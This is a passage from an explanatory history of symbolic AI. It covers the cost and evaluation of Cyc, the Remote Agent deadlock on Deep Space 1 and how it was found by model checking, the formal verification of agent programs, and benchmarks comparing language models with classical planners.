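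Lenat reported that by 1995, a hundred person-years of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. Lenat and Marcus put the total in 2023 at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a history based on archival research, gives about 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million. Cyc never made the promised breakthrough of learning by reading and then running its own experiments. Liu also estimates that the cost per assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015, but this could simply reflect improvement with practice, or a shift to business rules that customers had already written down.

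Lenat and Marcus describe almost all of Cyc's assertions as hand-written rules of thumb, which is hard to reconcile with the totals. Two thousand person-years is about 3.5 million working hours, or seven minutes for each of 30 million assertions. Cyc's builders had estimated that drawing out, entering and testing a single rule took about 80 minutes, and at that rate 30 million would take more than 20,000 person-years. Most of the assertions must have taken far less work, whether because they were simple or because software helped to produce them, so their number is a poor guide to how much common sense Cyc contains.

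In *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc, but the company selling it still had to interview experts and go through documents for each new customer. Cyc was supposed to make this work unnecessary by reading text itself, but it didn't understand English well enough. Lenat expected common sense to make reading possible, so the team kept adding it by hand.

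Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models could break the circle by translating English into CycL. They asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. In its translation, the date touched the object. Later models are much more capable, and they learn everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing it as rules, which fits the argument that general methods win as computing grows. Cyc's original ambition still survives in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a comprehensive store of knowledge that many AI systems could use.

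### A chemistry exam

Outsiders have had few chances to measure what this work achieved. In 2015 Gary Marcus, who later wrote the 2023 paper with Lenat, and Ernest Davis complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is sympathetic to Cyc's aims but says it had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the 1990s, possibly because the system is closed.

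The best independent test was the Halo Pilot, started in 2002 by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, Vulcan. Teams from Cycorp, SRI and Ontoprise had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. They then received 100 unseen exam questions, which they translated by hand into their own logical languages. Three chemistry professors graded the answers and the explanations.

All three systems scored close to the average human candidate, which was better than Vulcan had expected. But Cycorp got slightly fewer correct answers than the other two, even though Ontoprise had started with no existing store of knowledge. Cycorp lost some marks because its program sometimes gave several answers to a multiple-choice question. That does not explain why SRI did clearly better on the section that called for a little common sense. Cycorp's system was also the slowest. After all three teams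 had improved their systems, Cycorp's took about 27 hours to complete the exam, while Ontoprise's took nine minutes.

The test was not entirely fair to Cyc. Its team used only a fraction of Cyc's concepts, about 15,000, and a chemistry exam mostly tests what textbooks state. Still, Cyc's supporters expected general knowledge to make specialist knowledge easier to add, and the results showed no sign of that.

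### Which safety properties Cyc delivered

Lenat and Marcus argue that Cyc has capabilities that a trustworthy AI needs and that language models lack. Much of their evidence against language models is now out of date, including ChatGPT's reply that there was no way to know whether Romeo dies during the play. Their case for Cyc has three main parts.

*Step-by-step justification* has the best support. Cyc records the facts and rules behind each argument, and in the Halo Pilot it explained every answer it got right. The graders rarely found a mistake in the explanations, but they found Cyc's the hardest of the three to understand. Some ran to more than 16 pages, with the chemistry hard to find among the arithmetic.

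Justifications are more useful when someone can check their steps separately. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc took statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases and searched for a chain of causes that could explain each one. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the patient database. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many such predictions were correct.

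The same record includes *traceable sources*, since Cyc stores where each fact and rule came from. This is valuable for a medical finding that comes from a published study. But the source for "people love their children" is presumably the employee who typed it in, so an auditor would learn whom to ask but get no evidence that the rule is true.

*Correction of a single belief* is the least tested. An editor can add an exception or confine a rule to one microtheory, and a software tool warns her when a new assertion contradicts an old one. But if she deletes "people love their children" because it fails for some families, Cyc may still use another rule, about proud parents, to conclude that Ruth is smiling. It may also lose sensible conclusions about grief or inheritance that depended on the deleted rule. XCON's maintainers struggled with such interactions among 6,200 rules. Lenat and Marcus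 describe how correction works in a knowledge base thousands of times larger, but they don't report testing how often a change has only the intended effect.

### Renaming the symbols

All three properties assume that a person reading loves(Ruth, Mia) knows what it means to Cyc. McDermott (1976) warned against that assumption in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, eight years before Cyc began. He wrote that a programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", in a passage that *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces. He advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood anything. *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) extends the test to every suggestive name in a program.

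Applied to Ruth and Mia, the test gives the starting facts G1(G20, G21), G2(G20, G22) and G3(G22, G21). The six rules become:

1. G1(*x*, *y*) → G4(*x*, *y*)
2. G4(*x*, *y*) → G5(*x*, *y*)
3. G2(*x*, *z*) → G6(*x*, *z*)
4. G3(*z*, *y*) → G7(*z*, *y*)
5. G5(*x*, *y*) ∧ G6(*x*, *z*) ∧ G7(*z*, *y*) → G8(*x*)
6. G8(*x*) → G9(*x*)

The program derives G9(G20) exactly as it derived smiling(Ruth), so the derivation doesn't depend on the English names. The rules aren't specific to families, either. Every rule also holds for a factory control panel if we read, for example, "loves" as "monitors" and "smiling" as "lamp on". Pump *y* is on panel *x*'s main circuit, so it is on one of the panel's circuits, so the panel monitors it. The panel receives a signal *z* and therefore logs it. The signal reports that the pump has stopped, which is a serious fault, so the panel goes into alarm and its lamp lights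 up.

The best reply is that six rules are far too few, because a symbol gets its meaning from its role in the whole system. If Cyc also contains rules that anything in state G9 has a face, that a face is part of a head, and that whatever has a head was once born, the control panel no longer fits. Each further rule about love, children or smiling excludes more unintended readings, and Cyc has millions of rules. Lenat and colleagues built something like this into the first version, where each kind of relation had an entry stating how it connected to others. They distinguished six meanings of "grebes have small wings", including small for an aquatic bird and small compared with the rest of the grebe. These six meanings would still lead to different calculations if the symbols had random names.

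This reply answers McDermott only where the necessary rules have been written. An auditor who reads loves(Ruth, Mia) will expect Cyc to conclude that Ruth would be upset if Mia were hurt. Cyc won't unless someone has written a rule to that effect, and the label doesn't show whether anyone has. The auditor can find out by querying Cyc, but only if she thinks of the question. Relations among symbols also can't by themselves establish that G20 refers to a particular woman. Shakey's camera helped connect its symbols to physical objects, though unreliably, whereas Cyc depends on the people and databases that supply its facts.

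## Remote Agent and the model checking of agent programs

Remote Agent, a program written in the 1990s by NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory, kept a symbolic description of a spacecraft and, unlike Cyc, updated it from sensors. In May 1999 it commanded Deep Space 1, a probe millions of miles from Earth, for about a day and a half in total. Two years earlier, researchers at Ames had tried out model checking, the automatic search through every state a model can reach, on part of the program and found five errors. In flight, Remote Agent stopped because of a different error of the same kind as one of those five.

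### How Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft

Spacecraft normally follow a list of timed commands that a large ground team has prepared in advance. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, describe an alternative in which operators send goals, such as photographing certain asteroids, and the software works out the commands. Remote Agent had three main parts:

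- The *planner* took the goals for the coming period and the craft's current state, and produced a plan with flexible timing.
- The *executive* broke each activity into commands, sent them, and tried another method if one failed.
- *Livingstone*, the diagnosis program, had a model of how the components worked. It compared the commands with the sensor readings, inferred what state each component was in, and recommended repairs.

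The design therefore combined a planner, as in Shakey, with an executive that could respond to events, as in PRS. During the flight, engineers simulated a camera switch that was stuck on. The plan called for turning the camera off, which was impossible, so the planner made a new plan that left the camera on and allowed for the power it used. In a later test they simulated a faulty sensor, and Remote Agent correctly diagnosed a fault in the sensor rather than in the device it was measuring.

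The mission's managers also wanted to be able to stop Remote Agent without relying on its reasoning. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could shut it down. All its messages to the rest of the flight software went through a separate program that could cut them off.

Engineers had trouble testing Remote Agent, which could make its own plans. On one of the most realistic testbeds, they could run only ten tests in four weeks, so they ran hundreds of variations on cheaper simulators and fixed over 800 bugs in six months. Late tests still showed that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so the team prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if that happened.

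### Checking the lock table

The executive was hard to test because it ran several tasks at once, and the order of their steps could vary. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such tasks in about 5.6 trillion. Many of these orderings lead to the same state, so a model checker can explore each state once instead of trying every ordering. Two ten-step tasks have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, although different variable values multiply the number of states.

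*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied the Spin model checker in April and May 1997 to the part of the executive that managed locks. A task that takes photographs, for example, needs the camera to stay on. It enters "camera on" in a lock table, which prevents other tasks from turning the camera off. A separate database records what is currently true on board. If the camera fails, the database no longer agrees with the lock table. A background task called the daemon must detect this and ensure that tasks relying on the camera stop. The daemon is suspended most of the time and wakes when either the table or the database changes.

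The researchers checked two requirements. One was that a task must release all its locks before it ends. The other they wrote in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

□(property_broken → ◇tasks_informed).

The symbol □ means "at every moment", and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". The formula requires that whenever a locked property breaks, the program eventually informs the tasks that depend on it, which in this program meant terminating them. The formula sets no deadline, so a program that terminated the tasks a week later would satisfy it.

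Spin tests such a formula by looking for a run that violates it, in this case one in which a property breaks and the tasks are never informed afterwards. Because the model has finitely many states, an endless run must eventually revisit one, so Spin looks for a reachable loop in which the tasks remain uninformed. If it finds one, it prints the steps that lead there. If it searches the whole model and finds none, the formula holds for that model.

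Spin could not read the executive's roughly 3,000 lines of Lisp, so the researchers rewrote the relevant part by hand as a 500-line model. They left out most details that did not affect the lock table and allowed only a few tasks and properties. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about one week. Nearly all of that time was human labour, because the searches typically covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds.

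Of the five errors the study found, one violated the release requirement, three violated the temporal formula, and one only made some code run twice. In the release error, the daemon could interrupt a task that was about to release a lock, so the task ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected every other part of the task against such interruptions. They said the study had found errors they would probably have missed otherwise, along with a major design flaw.

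The errors were better evidence than a clean result would have been, because every error in the model turned out to be in the Lisp program too, but nobody proved that the model preserved all the program's errors. Both requirements were about coordination between tasks, so a task that pointed the camera at the Sun would pass if it locked the right properties and released them afterwards. To judge whether Remote Agent's plans were sensible, the team relied on tests, automatic checks against flight rules, and engineers who reviewed what the program had done in simulation.

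### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999, shortly after 11 a.m. Pacific time. At about 7 a.m. the next day, controllers realised that it had not turned off the ion engine as planned. Remote Agent's executive was stuck, though the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. Engineers used the executive's low-level commands to collect information and then ended the run.

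Two of the executive's tasks were each waiting for a signal from the other. Call them A and B. Task B signals event 1, which A waits for, and A signals event 2, which B waits for. Each event has a counter that goes up by one whenever a task signals it. Task A keeps its own copy of the counter for event 1 and compares the two before it waits, so that it will not wait for something that has already happened. Suppose that both numbers are 5:

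| Step | Task A | Task B | Counter for event 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds that its copy matches the counter and decides to wait | Ready to run | 5 |
| 2 | Has not yet started waiting when the system switches to B | Signals event 1 | 6 |
| 3 | Still paused | Starts waiting for event 2 | 6 |
| 4 | Resumes and starts waiting for event 1 | Still waiting | 6 |

A signal wakes only tasks already waiting, so the one in step 2 had no effect on A. While waiting, neither task could signal the other, so both waited indefinitely. If B had signalled a moment earlier, A would have seen the 6 and carried on. The remedy is to put the comparison and the wait inside a *critical section*, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

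One of the errors from 1997 had the same form. The daemon compared its counters and waited if nothing had changed. If a property broke after the comparison but before the wait began, the daemon missed the change. Havelund and colleagues had recommended a critical section there. But the code that failed in flight was in a different part of the executive, and the programmers had written it after the 1997 study ended. The Ames group had set out to evaluate model checking and did not have the resources to check the whole program.

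More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the error. In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the computer scientist Nicola Muscettola said there had been about 3,000 earlier runs on Earth. Even if those runs had been independent and matched flight conditions exactly, 3,000 successes would have shown with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 1,000. The conditions differed, because the order in which tasks run depends on what else the computer is doing.

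After the failure, the Ames group gave itself a weekend to find the error without help from the flight team. On Friday afternoon, some members started reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others built a model of those lines, and by Sunday morning a model checker had found the deadlock. The test was not completely blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and people on both sides recognised the pattern from 1997. This familiarity also helps explain why the final modelling took about two hours instead of weeks.

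The engineers quickly wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because there had been too little time to test it and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. They did accept new goals for a six-hour run, which the team had designed and tested overnight, and Remote Agent carried out the run on Friday. Operators could replace the goals in a day because they were data, but the managers considered even a small change to the code too risky. Before the flight, a review board had also rejected 18 of 66 requests to change the code, mainly because each change would have required more testing.

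The Friday run had a separate problem when supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence. According to Nayak and colleagues, this was the correct response to the information it had, but its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the actual state. The mismatch proved harmless, and JPL's announcement does not mention it. A flawless lock table could not have prevented the mismatch, because the missing confirmation was supposed to come from outside the executive.

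### From Java PathFinder to agent programs

Translating Lisp by hand was laborious, so the Ames group developed Java PathFinder (JPF), which at first translated Java programs into Spin's language. A later version runs the Java program itself on a special virtual machine, which can return to an earlier point and try a different ordering or input. This checks the actual program rather than a hand-written model that might omit an error.

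Many BDI interpreters are also written in Java. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, used JPF as the basis for AJPF, a checker for agent programs. AJPF runs an agent through one cycle of its interpreter, checks the requirement and continues. Its formulae can refer directly to what the agent has stored:

| Formula | When it is true of agent *a* |
|---|---|
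| B*ₐ* *f* | The agent's program can derive *f* from its beliefs |
| G*ₐ* *f* | *f* is one of its goals |
| I*ₐ* *f* | *f* is one of its goals and it has selected a plan for it |
| A*ₐ* *f* | The last action to change the environment was *a* doing *f* |

AJPF can check beliefs, goals and intentions only because the agent stores them as explicit mental states.

Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a robot with two plans. If it believes there is an obstacle, it should stop, and if it believes there is a path, it should follow the path. The requirement is that if it believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop, which can be written as

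□(B obstacle → ◇A stop).

There are only four combinations of beliefs to try. If the programmer has given the path plan priority, the checker will find the case where the robot believes there is both an obstacle and a path, and drives on. Dennis describes mistakes like this, in handling several things that happen at once, as typical of what the method finds.

The delivery robot that ran into a glass door could have passed the same check, because the formula holds for any robot that never believes there is an obstacle, even one with no sensors.

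Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in an earlier article also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, defend checking an agent's choices instead of their outcomes. Nobody can model the real world completely, so a proof that nothing bad will ever happen depends on assumptions that may be hard to find inside the model. They would rather prove that an agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, and use other methods to check how accurate its beliefs are. They compare this with how people judge a human pilot, who has behaved safely if she made the safest decision she could with the information available. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, and it lets investigators separate a bad decision from bad information, but it doesn't make passengers any safer when the information is bad.

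### Satellites in formation

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used AJPF on agents that controlled satellites flying in formation. A satellite in low orbit is in contact with a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass, so it has to deal with many faults alone. These satellites had thrusters on three axes, and each thruster had two fuel lines. The agent had to move its satellite to its assigned position and switch fuel lines if one ruptured.

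Conventional control software calculated the satellite's path and steered it. Another program turned measurements into beliefs for the agent, such as broken(*x*) when a thruster's output pressure fell too low. The developers had already tested the agents in simulation, where a "gremlin" program introduced faults, and on physical models in a laboratory. They had not written the code with verification in mind.

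To check the agent, the researchers replaced everything around it with an artificial environment. Each time the agent acted, this environment could give it any combination of a chosen set of beliefs. A thruster could break, recover and break again for no physical reason. A property that holds under these conditions will also hold on the real satellite, provided the agent receives no other kinds of belief and its beliefs change only when it acts.

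In such an erratic environment, however, a satellite might never receive a path to its position, or might follow the path and never arrive. The researchers therefore wrote their assumptions into the property. For a satellite assigned to the middle of a line, they were, in slightly simplified notation:

- PlanningSucceeds: □(A request_path(middle) → ◇B have_path(middle))
- ExecutionSucceeds: □(A follow_path → ◇B in_position(middle))

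The property to prove was then

PlanningSucceeds ∧ ExecutionSucceeds → ◇B maintaining(middle).

The proof shows that the agent will eventually believe it is holding its position if requests for a path always produce one and following that path always leads the agent to believe it has arrived. An engineer can identify these assumptions and test them separately. To conclude that the satellite really is in position, she also needs evidence that its position sensors are accurate.

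The researchers ran the checks on a MacBook with a dual-core processor:

| What AJPF proved | Faults or messages allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite will believe it is holding its position | No thruster faults | 33 | 10 s |
| It will believe this, or believe that a thruster is broken | Faults in *x*, *y* and *z* | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| It will believe it is holding its position, if switching fuel lines works and no fault forces it to give up | Faults in *x* only | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
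| The lead agent will believe the line is complete, if all four satellites respond | Reports from four satellites | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The lead agent never believes it has given one satellite two positions | Reports from four satellites | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| A satellite reports that it is in position only if it believes so | Orders to join or leave the line | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| After forming a square, the satellites will form a line, according to the lead agent's beliefs, if all four respond | Reports from four satellites | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

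The checks exposed gaps that the earlier tests had missed. For example, the agent had no suitable plan if it received a report of another broken thruster after abandoning a manoeuvre, or if a thruster it had just repaired failed again. The developers added plans for these cases. Fisher, Dennis and Webster report a related bug in a satellite agent, which could end up trying to reach two places at once if it was ordered to move elsewhere while recovering from a fault.

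The longest check in the table, that of the second property, proved one of the weakest results. An agent satisfies this property as soon as it believes that a thruster is broken, even if it does nothing about it. The third property is much closer to what an operator would want, but the researchers could prove it only when faults were limited to one thruster. When they added the conditions for the other two, the problem became too large to set up in a reasonable time.

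### State explosion and the remedies

The thruster problem is an example of *state explosion*, the exponential growth in the number of states as a system gains variables or processes. In these checks, an agent that can receive four yes-or-no reports has 16 possible combinations of input at each action, so a run of five actions has 16⁵, or about a million, possible sequences of input. A fifth report raises that to 32⁵, or about 34 million. The number of states can also grow exponentially with the number of agents, as Dennis and colleagues found in small simulated auctions.

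AJPF is also slow at examining each state, because it runs a Java interpreter for the agent language on top of JPF's slow virtual machine. Dennis and her co-authors compared it with an earlier system on a program for two rubbish-collecting robots. The earlier system translated the program for Spin, which took 65 seconds to cover 333,413 states. AJPF took nine hours, about 500 times as long, to cover only 23,655 states. However, AJPF can handle several agent languages, whereas the translation for Spin was specific to one.

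One way to reduce the number of states is to remove irrelevant detail. The event counters in Remote Agent could rise without limit, so an exact model would have had infinitely many states. For the check after the flight, the Ames group made the counter go from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. This shortcut can mislead because the counter appears unchanged after exactly three signals. The group later built a tool that replaced the counters with yes-or-no facts, such as whether a task's copy of the counter equals the counter itself, and used automated proof to ensure that the simpler program still covered everything the original could do.

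Restricting what the environment can do can also make an agent program faster to check. Dennis describes a cruise-control agent that can receive four reports: it is safe to accelerate, the car has reached the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. When any combination of reports was possible, the check covered 4,906 states and took 32 minutes. When the researchers assumed that drivers never press both pedals at once and accelerate only when it is safe, the check covered 1,677 states and took about eight minutes.

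Real drivers may not behave that way, so the researchers added a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks for violations of the assumptions while the car is in use. To test it, they removed the part of the agent that overrode unsafe acceleration. The agent still passed the restricted check but failed the unrestricted one. In a motorway simulation, the monitor correctly raised a warning when the driver accelerated unsafely. The proof no longer applied by then, and a designer still has to decide whether the car should hand over control, enter a safe mode or just record the event.

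Researchers can also check each component separately and deduce properties of the whole system from the results. Two components with 1,000 states each may have a million states together, but checking them separately covers only 2,000. The satellite study checked the lead agent separately from the others in this way. Researchers can combine results from different tools as well. For convoys of vehicles, they used AJPF to check each agent's decisions. They used another model checker, UPPAAL, to check how long a vehicle took to join, because AJPF's formulae cannot express deadlines.

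Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, in *CAN-verify*, tried to reduce the human effort instead. Their tool lets BDI programmers who know no formal logic write requirements in a fixed form of English, such as that a certain belief will eventually hold in all possible executions, and translates them into logic. In one example, a drone analyses volcanic dust and takes photographs at the same time. The tool found that the mission could fail if the dust task took the drone's working memory while the photo task took its storage, because each would then need what the other had. Doing the tasks one after the other solved the problem.

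CAN-verify doesn't avoid state explosion. For a robot patrolling a building, the time to build the model rose exponentially, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours, as the researchers increased the number of floors to 20. Xu and colleagues consider this acceptable because developers use the tool at the design stage. But a proof covers only the plan library the tool checked, so a developer who later adds or corrects a plan has to run the check again.

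### Rules of the air and ethical choices

An agent's designers may also want to prove that it follows rules written for people. Fisher, Dennis and Webster wrote an agent to fly an uncrewed aircraft in simulation and used AJPF to check it against three of the UK's Rules of the Air:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Aircraft approaching head-on, with a danger of collision, must turn right | □(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)) |
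| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | □(B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise → ¬B direction(right)) |
| Do not taxi without permission | □(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven) |

The agent satisfied all three formulae, but the formulae differ slightly from the rules. The first concerns which way the agent believes it is heading, so an aircraft with a faulty compass could satisfy it while turning left. The first two can also conflict. Suppose the agent believes that it is changing heading near an aerodrome, has no special instructions, and is meeting another aircraft head-on. The first formula then requires a belief that the second forbids, so an agent can satisfy both only if it never holds all those beliefs at once. Fisher, Dennis and Webster note that verification can reveal inconsistencies in the rules themselves.

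They also propose a general rule for avoiding harm:

B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬I φ.

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. This works as long as the agent has a harmless option. When an aircraft's engine fails, every available landing place may involve some harm, so the agent needs a way to rank the harms. Dennis and colleagues describe a related 2013 paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, as an initial step towards guaranteeing that an agent stays within certain bounds even when it receives or learns new plans. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Webster gave an agent an ethical policy for choosing among plans and verified that it chose the most ethical plan available, as far as it could tell from its beliefs.

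Suppose that the aircraft's designers rank injuring people as worse than damaging property, and damaging property as worse than breaking a rule of the air. The aircraft might reach a busy road, a field of crops, or a runway where it has no permission to land. It should choose the runway if it can and the road only as a last resort. Part of that requirement is

□(A land(road) → ¬B reachable(runway) ∧ ¬B reachable(field)).

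A model checker could confirm this for every combination of beliefs about the three places. The aircraft would still land on the road if it wrongly believed that the other two were out of reach. Someone also has to specify which harms each plan risks, and if they leave one out, the plan will look better than it is. The proof takes the ranking as given. If the designers had ranked the rules of the air above people's lives, an agent that followed that ranking would pass the corresponding check too.

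## Classical planners and language models on the same planning problems

STRIPS made its own plans, unlike the BDI agents that Dennis and her co-authors checked. Researchers can now test symbolic programs and learned systems on the same planning problems. The symbolic programs are classical planners, the successors of STRIPS, and the learned systems are large language models, networks trained mainly to predict text. GPT-3 solved about 1% of a set of very small planning problems. In a 2026 comparison, the best language model tested solved slightly more large problems than the best classical planner.

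### How the test works

Each problem is written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which grew out of the STRIPS notation. One file defines the domain by listing the available actions and their preconditions and effects. Another gives the objects, initial state and goal of a single task. Each system returns a plan, and a separate validator, usually VAL, checks it by simulating one action at a time. The validator rejects the plan if an action's precondition is false when its turn comes, or if the goal is unmet at the end.

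Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, built a set of such tests for language models. Their best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time. In one problem, a yellow block is on an orange block, a red block is on a blue block, and the goal is to have orange on red. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. The validator checks the shortest plan like this:

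| Action | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow; orange is clear |
| Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange; red is clear | Orange is on red |

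GPT-4's answer had six steps because it also moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. The validator accepted it, since this test only requires a plan that works.

PlanBench can present the problem in English and convert the model's answer back into PDDL for the validator. Using English helped early models. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the Blocksworld problems in English and 12.5% in PDDL.

### Why testers change the names

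Blocksworld is a textbook example, so a language model's training data probably includes many solved cases. The model might produce a correct plan by working through the preconditions, or by reproducing a common pattern such as clearing a tower from the top. To tell these apart, testers replace the names of actions, objects and relations with misleading words or random strings. "Unstack yellow from orange" might become "k7 q2 q9". The preconditions and effects stay the same, so the same plans work. Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, because it never uses the meanings of the words. McDermott had proposed renaming to stop programmers from reading too much into their programs' symbols, and testers use it here to check whether the program's own performance depends on familiar names.

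*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested a language model on Blocksworld problems with a growing share of the symbols renamed. The model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no symbols renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed. The model always attempted an answer, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible.

A model that solves renamed problems can't be relying on familiar words alone. A model's failure on them is harder to interpret, because people also reason worse about meaningless strings. GPT-4 still solved only about 10% of the renamed problems when testers gave it the key for translating the new names back, so unfamiliar vocabulary was not its only difficulty.

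### PlanBench from GPT-3 to o1

For several years, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested language models on the same 600 Blocksworld problems, each of which has three to five blocks and needs at most 16 steps. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested the GPT models of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 1,000 solved examples raised its score only to about 20%. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview about a week after its release. Unlike the earlier models, o1 had been trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

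| System | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison across rows is rough, because the prompts for the GPT models included one solved example and those for o1-preview included none. But the jump in performance is far too large for that difference to explain.

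The o1 model took about 40 seconds per problem with ordinary names and 111 seconds with random strings, while Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second on a personal computer. Running o1 cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. On 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview's success rate dropped to 24%.

The same study included 100 problems with impossible goals. The model labeled 27 of them impossible and produced a full plan for 54. This matters for safety because people sometimes want to know that no plan exists, for instance that no sequence of steps would let an attacker into a network. A validator can't establish this by rejecting the model's plans, since a valid plan that the model didn't produce might still exist.

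For solvable problems, the validator restores the guarantee that every plan returned is correct according to the PDDL model, however unreliable the system that wrote it. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave the validator's error messages to o1-preview and let it try again. Within seven rounds, it solved 98% of the larger Blocksworld problems, and the cost of the experiment rose from $52 to $139. On Sokoban, its success rate rose from 13% to 44%.

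### Language models catch up

By late 2025, small Blocksworld problems were too easy to separate the best systems. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Some tasks had hundreds of objects. The models received the PDDL files and had one attempt at each task, without tools. The classical planner, LAMA, had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes per task. GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and LAMA solved 204.

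| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: paint a floor with robots | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: carry passengers in a lift | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers: collect samples and images | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to their places | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: collect spanners to tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 |
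| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 204 | 205 | 152 |

The totals are tied, but the results differ widely by domain. GPT-5 was ahead of LAMA in two domains and behind in five, and without Spanner, LAMA would have led by 189 to 160. In Spanner, each spanner works only once and the worker can't walk back for more, so a planner can search for a long time after leaving one behind. The solution, picking up enough spanners on the way, is easy to put into words, and GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks.

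GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks after renaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total fell much less, from 155 to 146, and it solved more Blocksworld tasks after renaming (28) than before (21). Because each model had one attempt per task, some of this may be luck. Gemini also wrote much longer chains of thought for the renamed tasks.

In a 2026 version of the study, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, a small lead over the best planner, which solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 with the names replaced, so it wasn't just recalling familiar phrases about blocks and lifts.

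Planners still need far fewer resources to run. GPT-5's answers cost about $100 in total. The open model DeepSeek R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more of graphics memory, more than a hundred times the memory LAMA had.

### Very long plans and shortest plans

*Any* valid plan counts in those comparisons. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked how close Google's Gemini 3 Pro came to the shortest one. They used Blocksworld problems for which the minimum is easy to calculate. If *T* is the set of blocks named in the goal and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b*, the shortest plan has

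Σ 2·depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1)

steps, with the sum running over the blocks in *T*. Removing each covering block takes two steps, and so does placing each goal block except the bottom one. In the PlanBench example, one block covers orange and nothing covers red, which gives 2 + 2 = 4.

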